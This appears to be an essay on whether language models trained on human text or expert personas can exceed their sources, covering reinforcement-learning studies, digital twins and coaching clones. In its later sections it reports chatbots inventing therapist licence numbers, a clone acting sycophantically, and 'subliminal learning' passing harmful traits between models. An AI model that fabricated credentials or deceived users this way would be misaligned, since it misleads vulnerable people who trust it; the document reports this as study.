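1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ = 92%

Training that raised a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 60% would make the model much more useful, but the model could already solve that problem occasionally before the training.

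The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts, one large base model solved about 9% more of a set of problems than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On one competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

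Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in one set and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 that the base model had answered. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger one beat its own base model at every number of attempts, so learning from the stronger model had added ability that practice had not.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses mainly to problems the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a batch of eight attempts has only an 8% chance of including a correct solution, so training usually has none to strengthen.

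If reinforcement learning merely made the base model's most likely outputs even more likely, sampling at a low temperature might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried a similar method that in effect applies a low temperature to complete solutions instead of single tokens. They report that it matched reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat it, without using any rewards.

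It didn't work as well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on 120 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition and found no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. They then ran a small base model alongside its trained version. Wherever the two models' favorite next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice, and they let the base model write everything else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens:

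| | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own favorite token wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Trained model's favorite token wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Those few tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement. About a third of it came from one opening word, which the trained model had learned to use every time. The rest depended mostly on decisions the base model would not usually have made, such as checking whether two families of solutions overlapped. Making the base model more consistent was not enough, so the trained model had learned something from the rewards about which choices to make. Still, the base model could carry out nearly all of the reasoning once it was given those choices.

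### When practice does extend a model

Other researchers have found gains that selection doesn't easily explain. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models entirely on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew what the models had read. The first stage used only problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on problems of different lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

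On problems of 2 to 10 operations, practice improved the first attempt but didn't increase the share solved within 128 attempts, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. Practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations did increase that share on longer problems, by as much as 42%. The base model could occasionally solve the practice problems, so there was some success to reward. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too hard for the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest repeatedly choosing new problems at the edge of the model's ability, since that edge moves as the model improves.

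*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice creates new abilities by making individual steps reliable enough to chain together. Suppose a model gets each step right 60% of the time and practice raises this to 95%. If the steps are independent, the chance of solving a 10-step problem rises from 0.6% to 60%. For a 50-step problem, it rises from about one in 120 billion to 8%. Nobody would have seen the model solve the longer problem before practice, though one could say it already had the ability because it could do each step some of the time.

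Practice can teach a model to combine what it knows, but it doesn't always. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that a model trained on a number puzzle could reuse parts of its solutions in larger puzzles and in arrangements it had not seen. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that models learned to solve chains of three to five problems if they had first seen examples with two. Without those examples they made no progress, even though they could solve each part. In *OMEGA* (2025), practice improved accuracy on familiar kinds of problem, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

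These results are mostly compatible. Practice mainly makes rare successes common, but it can do more than that when each new problem is only slightly harder than the last. Most of the experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake its base model. The experiments also compared models with other models, not with human experts. In a million attempts, a base model might produce just once a correct proof that nobody has thought of. Picking out that proof would only be selecting from what the model could already produce, but the proof would still be new to mathematicians.

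### The proofs of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude, the company's language model. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

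Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 parts without error. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct and proved the right statement.

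No model could have copied this proof from human text, because mathematicians had tried to find one for more than 160 years without success. A system that starts with human text can therefore exceed the best human experts, at least in mathematics. The answer on the book's website that described language models as "not quite there yet", drafted in early 2025, is now out of date.

The proof is much weaker evidence about imitation alone. After models like Claude learn from text, developers train them further with reinforcement learning. Lean can also reject a false step no matter how convincing it looks, which gives mathematics something like the exact score in Go. A system with a checker can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Claude also worked on the proof with Alpöge, who is an expert. To find out what imitation contributed, someone would have to give the base model the same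 problem and the same number of attempts without any of this help.

Both sides have some support. Claude learned the language and most of the methods of mathematics from human text, which evidently didn't prevent a discovery. But the checked proofs and rewarded practice are what Silver and Sutton said would be needed. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had already said that the original question, about a model trained only to predict human text, no longer mattered in practice by 2024 because developers had added so many other kinds of training.

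### When one person wrote all the text

The prediction argument can apply to one person's text, such as Brahe's journal, but only if that person recorded things that don't come from their own judgment. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the argument with doctors' written records, and that version can apply to a single doctor if the records include what happened to the patients.

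Suppose the dermatologist's notes describe 1,000 similar pale moles. She orders biopsies for 100 of them, more or less at random, and the laboratory finds 10 melanomas. If a user asks a model trained on these notes what she would do with another pale mole, the best answer is that she would probably leave it alone. If the user asks what the laboratory would find, the best answer is a 10% chance of melanoma, which is a good reason to order a biopsy. The model can therefore reproduce her systematic error or help correct it, depending on the question. The correction comes from the laboratory results in her notes, so she could have made it herself by counting them.

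A person who writes only opinions leaves nothing like this to learn from. If an adviser recommends the same bad investment in every book, a model might learn to predict the adviser's mistakes better than the adviser's closest friends could, but that wouldn't make it better at investing.

One expert also writes too little text to train a model from scratch. Someone who wrote 2,000 words a day for 40 years would leave about 29 million words. Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models on 10 billion tokens just to teach them arithmetic problems with up to 10 operations. A network trained only on one person's writing would probably struggle to produce good sentences, let alone discover something the writer had missed. In practice, a developer would start with a base model. A modern one could predict much of Brahe's table because its training text includes Kepler's laws.

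## When an expert's persona is put on a language model, whose abilities does the result have?

A developer can add an expert's manner, views or knowledge to a base model in several ways, and the method partly determines how much of these the copy acquires. Usually a company has already trained the base model to follow instructions as well as to predict text.

### Three ways to add a person to a model

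The dermatologist tends to leave pale spots alone. Suppose a patient writes to her clone: "A pale pink spot on my arm has been growing for six months. Should I have it checked?" The right answer is yes, because some melanomas have little or no pigment.

The easiest method is to put instructions in the prompt, the text a model receives along with the user's question. The prompt might describe the model as a blunt dermatologist with thirty years of experience who avoids jargon. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so all the medical knowledge still comes from the base model. The clone would probably tell the patient, bluntly, to have the spot checked. It avoids her systematic error because the prompt doesn't include it.

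A prompt can also include examples of how a person behaves. Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to an AI Mirror*, had people comfort a chatbot that played a friend in need, then wrote each person's conversational style and ways of giving support into the prompt of a chatbot that imitated them. In an experiment with 180 people, users felt more engaged with copies of themselves than with a generic counselor persona. This doesn't show that the copies gave better support.

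The second method is retrieval. The developer cuts the expert's books, articles and transcripts into passages, and a program turns each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The program does the same with each question, then adds the passages with the most similar numbers to the prompt. For the pink spot, it might find a page where the dermatologist writes that pale spots are rarely worth a biopsy. If the model follows that page, the clone imitates her more closely but gives worse advice. Retrieval can also supply facts that the base model lacks, such as unpublished results from her clinic. When the search finds nothing useful, the model answers from its general knowledge, and the patient may not notice the difference.

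The third method, fine-tuning, continues the model's training on the expert's words. If the developer trains it on 5,000 of the dermatologist's replies to patients, the weights change so that replies like hers become more likely. Since she usually tells people with pale spots to wait, the clone will lean toward the same advice, but there will be no source passage to check it against. The clone will also apply her habits to subjects she never wrote about, so it may express opinions she never held.

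Developers can combine all three methods, but in each case most of the general knowledge still comes from the base model.

### A philosopher and his model

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, gave the model the same questions as if someone were interviewing Dennett, and collected four of its answers to each without choosing the best ones.

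Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his real answer out of the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing but below the 80% that the researchers had predicted. If the experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize the real answer, they recognized it about 39% of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

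The experts were judging resemblance, and an answer can resemble Dennett's but be a poor argument or wrong about what he believed. Dennett thought most of the model's answers were fairly good but a few badly misrepresented his views. Fine-tuning had made the model more likely to write the kind of thing he wrote, but without a list of his beliefs to check an answer against, it could answer just as fluently where his works left a question open.

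GPT-3's original training data probably included a good deal about Dennett, so we can't tell from the 51% how much of the resemblance came from the fine-tuning.

### Digital twins of ordinary people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, did compare copies of individuals with the same model without a persona. Its "digital twins" were language models prompted to answer as a particular real person would. Each prompt contained that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, spending and other subjects, about 128,000 characters in all. The researchers then ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, on 1,784 of these people and their twins.

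To measure accuracy, they divided the average difference between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too.

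| Information the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the plain model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and political party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all the accuracy came from the plain model. Adding the person's 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.014, and 14 demographic facts gave almost the same gain. The full set of answers helped more with the correlation, which was still weak at 0.197. The two measures can differ because a twin can rank people correctly while getting each person's answer wrong. If two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 5 are as far off as predictions of 3 and 3, but only the first pair puts the two people in the right order.

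The twins' answers were also closer to the plain model's than to those of the people they copied, with an average gap of 0.175 of the scale from the plain model and 0.252 from the person. Peng and colleagues compare the plain model to a prior, the guess someone makes about a person before learning anything about them. The personal information moves that guess in roughly the right direction but not far enough. The twins varied less than the people did in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

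These figures look worse than the earlier results of Park and colleagues, whose simulations drew on two-hour interviews. Part of the difference comes from how the results were scored. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier study calculated correlations across questions for each person. Most people rate honesty as more important than punctuality, for example, so a model that predicts this will get a good correlation for almost anyone, even if it can't predict how people differ.

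It may also be hard for any method to do much better with this information. Peng and colleagues gave an ordinary machine-learning program the same personal data, along with up to 650 other participants' actual answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins had seen no answers to the new questions, so their correlation of 0.197 is reasonable, though far from what a copy of a person would achieve.

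The twins did best overall with the ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, which gave a correlation of 0.232. Using a newer base model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, did not make them match the participants more closely, and neither did fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the participants' data.

### Knowing more than the source

On questions with objectively correct answers, the twins, unlike their human sources, tended to show perfect knowledge. The twins also chose answers associated with stronger quantitative reasoning. Peng and colleagues call this hyper-rationality and think it probably comes from the base model. They suggest that twins might work better as well-informed advisers than as exact copies of people.

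Some of the twins' humanlike mistakes may have come from the base model too. People often keep whatever option is preselected for them. The twins showed this "default effect" strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one the researchers designed. The model's training data probably included the famous experiment, and the twins repeated its published result. So a clone that makes a typical human error may not have learned it from the person it copies.

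Extra knowledge improves a clone's advice only if the clone uses it. Yudkowsky's actress may know better than her character, but the audience still hears the character's mistakes. If a model plays a doctor who doesn't know about pale melanomas, its most faithful reply to the patient with the pink spot will be wrong, even if the model knows about them.

### A chess model that played down to its players

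*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes a model that played below its ability in this way. Karvonen trained a 50-million-parameter network to predict the next character in the move records of 16 million Lichess games. The network never received the players' ratings, but estimating their strength would help it predict their moves, since weak and strong players choose differently.

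To test whether the network made such an estimate, Karvonen fitted a weighted sum of its internal values to the players' ratings. The sum correctly separated players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 in 90.5% of cases. The same procedure was correct in 69.3% of cases on an untrained network, so training had added information about skill that was harder to get from the moves alone.

Karvonen then changed the estimate directly. He averaged the network's internal values over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference, v, is a list of numbers that points from weak play toward strong play. During a game, he could add it to the network's internal values, x:

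x′ = x + αv

where α sets the size of the change. A negative α makes the network play worse. The table shows its score against the weakest level of Stockfish over 5,000 games for each setting, counting a draw as half a win:

| | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

A game that opens with twenty random moves looks like one between two terrible players. When Karvonen applied a skill estimate to 4,000 such games, it classed 99.4% of them as low-skill. The network apparently went on to predict the moves such players would make, so it played badly itself. Adding the skill vector multiplied its score by 2.6 without teaching it anything, so the network must already have had the extra ability.

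The strange positions probably caused some of the weakness too, since few like them would have appeared in training. In normal games, the vector helped very little. The average rating in the training games was 1690, higher than the network could reach, so imitating those games would rarely have required it to play below its ability.

A low temperature would not have restored the missing skill, because the most likely move in a game that looks like a beginner's is a beginner's move. KataGo's later network trained on human Go games lets the user set the level of play explicitly, by choosing the rank to imitate.

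The digital twins had the opposite problem, in that they used knowledge their sources lacked. This is possibly because companies train language models like GPT-4.1 to give correct and helpful answers, whereas Karvonen's network learned only to predict what players would do. Whether a clone performs only at its source's level may therefore depend on how strongly its training favors accuracy over imitation.

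### Does telling a model to be an expert make it more accurate?

Most evidence suggests that telling a model it is an expert, as many prompting guides recommend, does not unlock hidden skill the way Karvonen's vector did. If it did, an expert's persona might improve a model's answers even if the expert added no knowledge.

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 personas, including lawyers, mothers and software engineers, on nine models from four families. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects. No persona did significantly better overall than having no persona, and some did worse. Personas that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for legal questions, were only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than mismatched ones. Telling a model that it was *talking to* a lawyer worked slightly better than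 telling it that it *was* one.

For nearly every question, at least one of the 162 personas led to the right answer, though with that many attempts at a multiple-choice question, some will succeed by luck. Picking the best persona for each question would have improved the results a great deal, but Zheng and colleagues had to know the correct answers to pick it. Their methods for predicting the best persona in advance mostly did little better than choosing at random.

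The models in that study are now old, but later tests had similar results. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes research at the University of Pennsylvania's business school that tested six language models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that the effect depends on the task. On a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks, which another language model graded out of 10, long personas had these effects:

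| Task | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Extracting information from a text | +0.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

Scores for writing and role-play also rose. Hu and colleagues think a persona helps with format, tone and following instructions, but interferes with recalling facts and with exact reasoning. In one example, a model was asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when the prompt made it a mathematics expert. The error was an unintended loss of ability rather than a faithful copy of someone's weakness, because the prompt had not asked for a bad mathematician.

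A grader may also reward answers that only look more expert. Hu and colleagues say that the science persona added no new facts but gave the answers a structure closer to what the grading model expected. A clone of a respected doctor could impress patients in the same way without being right more often.

*Principled Personas* (2025) is more favorable to expert personas, finding that they often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, frequently made models less accurate, even the largest ones. A persona based on a real person usually contains many such details.

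All these studies used invented experts described in a few words or paragraphs. Writing "you are a dermatologist" gives a model no facts about skin, but a real dermatologist's case notes might. The results therefore apply best to clones made from a short description, and they don't rule out gains from giving a model a real expert's knowledge.

### What a model learns from another model's words

If an expert leaves too few examples of the work itself, a developer may use one language model to write thousands of conversations in the expert's style and then fine-tune another on them. The copy then learns partly from the model that wrote the conversations.

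*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that smaller models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers learned its confident style but not its accuracy. People at first rated the imitations as competitive with ChatGPT, but tests of knowledge and ability showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

Copying another model can add ability if the examples teach the task itself. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from a stronger one solved mathematics problems that its base model could not. Whether an expert's clone gains ability depends largely on whether the training text shows how to work out an answer or just what an answer sounds like.

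A model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes chose the teacher's. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies could also produce harmful answers.

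According to Nature Asia (2026), the effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same underlying model, such as GPT-4.1. The traits were also simple, so the experiments don't show whether something as complicated as clinical judgment could pass between models this way.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights, W₀, and adds a limited correction:

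W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are small tables of numbers that training adjusts, α sets the size of the correction, and r, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. In one experiment, the teacher loved wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and after training in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. In these tests, the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA.

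It also depended on the prompt. The student had trained with a standard opening line that said it was Qwen, the name of the model. When Nief and colleagues removed that line before asking about animals, the 50% fell to 13%. Their experiments used small models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them, so we don't know whether the same explanation holds there.

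Subliminal learning gives little reason to think that an expert's books pass on hidden skill. The effect seems to need a teacher and a student that share a base model, and an expert and their clone don't. If a developer uses a model to write practice conversations for the clone, any hidden traits that pass through them would be that model's, not the expert's.

### Finding out what the expert contributed

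Peng and colleagues could separate the person's contribution from the base model's because they also tested the model without a persona. The same comparison works for skill, given an outside standard. Suppose the dermatologist and several versions of the model each diagnose the same 200 cases, with these invented results:

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 140 |
| Plain model | 170 |
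| Model told that it is a dermatologist | 168 |
| Plain model with passages from her work | 176 |
| Full clone, with her passages and her persona | 172 |

The clone diagnosed 32 more cases correctly than the expert did, but the plain model diagnosed 30 more, so at most a small part of the clone's lead comes from her. Her written knowledge seems to have added six correct diagnoses, and the instruction to speak as her seems to have reduced that gain by four. A patient who cared only about the diagnosis would do best with a model that had her passages but didn't speak as her.

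Differences this small can easily be luck. Suppose adding her passages corrected the model's answer in 18 cases and made it wrong in 12. If the passages were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. The developer would need many more cases to be confident that the passages helped.

The controls must also match how the developer built the clone. Hu and colleagues found that models trained heavily on worked reasoning did better at reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona, whether or not it fitted the task. They attribute this to the extra text in the prompt. A fair test would therefore compare the dermatologist's material with the same amount of text from another dermatologist. If the clone was fine-tuned, the test would compare it with the same model fine-tuned on another dermatologist's replies.

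The cases where the dermatologist and the plain model disagree are the most informative. When only she is right, a correct answer from the clone suggests that the clone has gained some of her skill. When only the model is right, as with the pink spot, a wrong answer suggests that the clone has picked up her error. A clone could often do both and still get the same total score as the plain model.

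Comparing the clone with the plain base model can still give a well-known expert too little credit. If her textbooks were in the base model's training data, the plain model has already learned from her, and the comparison measures only what the clone's additional material contributed. Cases from her unpublished records would give a cleaner test, because they could not have been in that training data.

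## What do coaching and therapy clones inherit, and do they help as much as their source?

Many of the clones people can now pay to talk to are clones of coaches. Like the dermatologist's clone, they are language models with one person's material and manner added. But no laboratory test can confirm whether a coach's advice was right, so it is hard to know which of the coach's ideas are worth copying or whether the clone helps.

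### Five people and their clones

Steno.ai built an "AI Twin" of the coach Tony Robbins. On the company's website, Regan writes that Steno trained it on decades of Robbins's seminars, books and interviews and cloned his voice. Robbins promotes it as a way for anyone to have "a life-changing conversation with me". His official help page lists it at $99 a month. Private coaching with him can cost more than $1 million.

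The relationship coach Matthew Hussey and the self-help author Gabby Bernstein both offer AI clones built with the company Delphi. Newser's *AI Puts Tony Robbins at Your Beck and Call* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, says Delphi combines several language models with its own software and years of books, talks and workshops. Hussey launched Matthew AI in late 2024 and charges $39 a month for it. He says it has handled more than a million conversations. Gizmodo puts the total time at 1.9 million minutes, or nearly 16 years of full-time work for one person. Rude Vulture's *Self-Help Gurus Are Raking It In Thanks to Their AI Chatbots* reports that Hussey has since invested in Delphi and that Bernstein's clone draws on 20 years of her books, lectures, workshops and meditations.

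In a 2024 keynote for coaches, Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology (the study of what makes people thrive), presented a chatbot called Ask Martin as an example of how technology could help coaches with their clients. The Institute of Coaching, which published the talk, describes the chatbot as based on his work and talks, but doesn't name its builder or mention whether anyone asked his permission first.

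In a talk at the SXSW festival, the therapist Esther Perel described a clone of herself that she had learned about from a friend, according to Women's Agenda's *The perils of the other 'AI'*. A man had trained an "AI Esther Perel" on her podcast to help him through a breakup. Perel was partly flattered, but she also felt plagiarized and worried about the clinical and ethical implications. The man said the clone was better than she was because it was knowledgeable, always available and never distracted by an earlier session. Its availability and freedom from distraction are advantages in volume and consistency, and its knowledge could have come from the base model.

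The companies behind a service called YesChat agreed to pay Robbins $1 million and destroy an AI that used his name and image without authorization. Permission matters legally, but it is a poor guide to the quality of a clone's advice, because authorized and unauthorized clones can draw on the same published books.

### What the clone gets from the expert

Suppose someone who has just moved to a new city tells a clone, "I feel flat and I don't know why." Seligman's PERMA model divides well-being into positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, so his clone might look for the missing one. The Robbins app steers people toward action, with questions such as "What's one thing you can do right now?" Perel's clone might ask about friends and family. The Australian Psychological Society reports that when an interviewer asked Perel whether she would advise clients against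 relationships with AI companions, she said she would first ask whether they had people in their lives and got out of the house.

All three clones could run on the same base model and still give different advice. Any of them might be right, but an underactive thyroid can also make a person feel flat, and none of these approaches is designed to detect it.

A clone can also inherit an explanation that its source has given up. In the 1960s, Seligman and Steven Maier found that dogs given electric shocks they couldn't stop later made little effort to escape shocks they could have avoided. They concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, and "learned helplessness" became one of the best-known ideas in psychology. In 2016, after reviewing decades of brain research, Maier and Seligman wrote that they had got it backward. They now held that passivity is the automatic reaction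 to prolonged bad events, and that animals overcome it by learning that they have some control. Scientific American's *Review of The Hope Circuit* describes Seligman asking a room of new graduates to toast the dorsal raphe nucleus, the brain region involved, and explaining how learning can overcome the passivity.

A clone built from all of Seligman's work would have about fifty years of writing that gives the old explanation of helplessness and only a few years that give the new one. Suppose its library has 400 passages with the old explanation and 40 with the new. If the program retrieves five passages roughly at random, all five will give the old explanation about 62% of the time. The clone would then probably answer a question about why people give up the way Seligman would have in 1990. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help, because the old explanation is more common in his writing.

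The base model's training data probably covers the revision, so the base model might give a more current answer than the clone. Anyone could test this by asking both the same question, since the correct answer is published. Regan's account of the Robbins twin includes only the number of users, their ratings and their comments, with no test of accuracy.

The outdated explanation might do little harm here, since both versions suggest helping people find something they can control. An outdated claim about medication or trauma could be more serious. Removing the old passages would require going through the whole library and deciding whether the expert still believes each claim.

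The expert's work also keeps changing after the developer collects the material. In May 2026, the Positive Psychology Center (2026), which Seligman directs, reported that he was concentrating on agency, the belief that one can influence the world. His book on the subject was due in September 2026. The clone he presented in 2024 doesn't include this work unless someone has added it.

Coaches' advice may suit the people who usually seek them out better than it suits everyone else. Suppose a coach's advice helps 70% of people who aren't depressed and 30% of those who are. If a tenth of the people at the coach's seminars are depressed, the advice helps 66% of the audience. If half the users of the coach's clone are depressed, the same advice helps only 50% of them. The clone could therefore copy the coach perfectly and still help a smaller share of people, because its users differ from the coach's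 audience.

Some depressed people appear to use these apps. In a review on the Robbins app's App Store page, a user with severe depression that had resisted treatment compares the clone to "a magic antidepressant pill". The app may have helped this user, but Robbins's seminars and books are about motivation and success, and nothing in Regan's description suggests that the material shows how to recognize when a depressed person is getting worse.

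### What the expert can do that the clone can't

Perel's podcasts include recorded therapy sessions, so her clone probably had more examples of its source at work than one built from self-help books. But a transcript leaves out most of what she reacts to. If a client says "I'm fine" while looking away, the transcript records only the words, which are also all the clone receives when a user says the same thing.

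A voice app could pick up some of this from a person's tone, but current ones handle even silence poorly. The Robbins help page tells users to respond within 10 seconds to keep a call active, while a therapist who asks a hard question may want the client to think for longer than that.

Clones can follow up to some extent. The Robbins twin remembers people's names, goals and earlier conversations. In Regan's example, it asks a user about the push-ups he had planned to do between meetings. But it can only go by what he tells it, whereas a therapist might notice that he looks exhausted.

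The expert can also find out that a piece of advice went badly and stop giving it. Delphi notifies coaches when their clone can't answer a question, so they can answer it themselves. These notifications reveal gaps in the clone's material, but not mistakes that the clone makes fluently.

A licensed therapist who harms a client can face a complaint, a lawsuit or the loss of the license. It's less clear who is responsible when a clone harms someone. Rude Vulture argues that the coaches are shielded from direct responsibility, although the clones give advice in their voice and with their authority. Delphi's clones refer people who mention self-harm to a hotline, and coaches can block whole subjects. These precautions are sensible, but they work only when the software recognizes the danger.

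Some therapists think that even a perfect copy of their words would leave something out. Balick (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Psyche*, reports on an October 2026 summit about why it isn't the same when a chatbot says exactly what a therapist would. One possible reason is that the client knows the therapist has chosen to care about them. That may well matter, but it would take a trial to show how much, because people might also get better from the words alone.

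### What the base model adds

Regan writes that Steno trains each twin "exclusively" on one person's content. But the Robbins twin must also have learned from other material, since it answers in more than 23 languages and is unlikely to have learned them all from his seminars. An App Store reviewer asked it about their own heritage and culture, which they doubted Robbins knew in depth. The reviewer guessed that the developers had added his material to an established language model, and called the result a "very knowledgable version of Tony".

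The base model's extra knowledge is useful when it's correct. But the user hears all of it in Robbins's voice, and may trust the base model's advice about a pension or a medicine because of his reputation.

A model can also make things up to fit its role. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* found that therapist chatbots made by Instagram users invented license numbers and qualifications when asked for their credentials. These chatbots played fictional therapists, but clones of real ones could make things up for the same reason. A real therapist would answer with a license number, so a model imitating a therapist is likely to give one too. Similarly, a clone might invent a former client or a study because its source often talks about clients and studies.

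It is harder to notice when a clone agrees too readily. The Conversation describes CarynAI, a clone of the influencer Caryn Marjorie that began offering fans sexual experiences without her knowledge, as "almost wholly subservient to its users". CarynAI was a companion, not a coach, but coaching clones run on the same kind of model. If clients pay a coach to challenge them, a clone that gives in as soon as they object lacks much of what they pay for.

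The clearest evidence of this tendency in general chatbots comes from Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*. They wrote messages from two fictional clients and had 17 licensed therapists reply by text, as if to real people. One client's family disapproved of his girlfriend. The other had depression and social anxiety and went on to mention suicidal thoughts. The researchers sent the same messages to general-purpose chatbots and counted what each side did:

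| Average per therapist or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Explanations of psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmations | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots gave more than twice as many suggestions and asked for detail about half as often. The therapists then read some of the chatbots' conversations. They liked the empathy, but most thought therapy should be "inquiry rather than advice". One compared the chatbots' directive tone to that of a trainee who wants to help. Another objected when a chatbot criticized a client's girlfriend after hearing only his side.

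The clients' messages were scripted, so they stayed the same whatever the therapists or chatbots asked. The study therefore shows that therapists ask more questions, but not whether those questions led to better help. The chatbots date from May 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Self-help books contain a lot of advice and few questions meant for a particular reader. A clone built from them will probably give even more advice than the plain model, unless its makers work against this. Regan says Steno spent months on things like how Robbins asks questions, so at least one company has tried.

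### What the trials show

None of the following trials compares a clone with the person it copies. Such a trial would be hard to arrange, partly because most of these people have little time. At Robbins's private rate, treating 100 people would cost more than $100 million. The best evidence is on therapy chatbots that don't imitate anyone in particular.

The best known is Therabot, which is not a copy of any single therapist. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College began work on it in 2019. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people with depression, an anxiety disorder or an eating disorder used it on their phones for four weeks, while a comparison group of 104 had no access to it. Fast Feed's *The first trial of generative AI therapy shows it might help* reports that users' symptoms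 fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by an average of 19% among users at risk of eating disorders.

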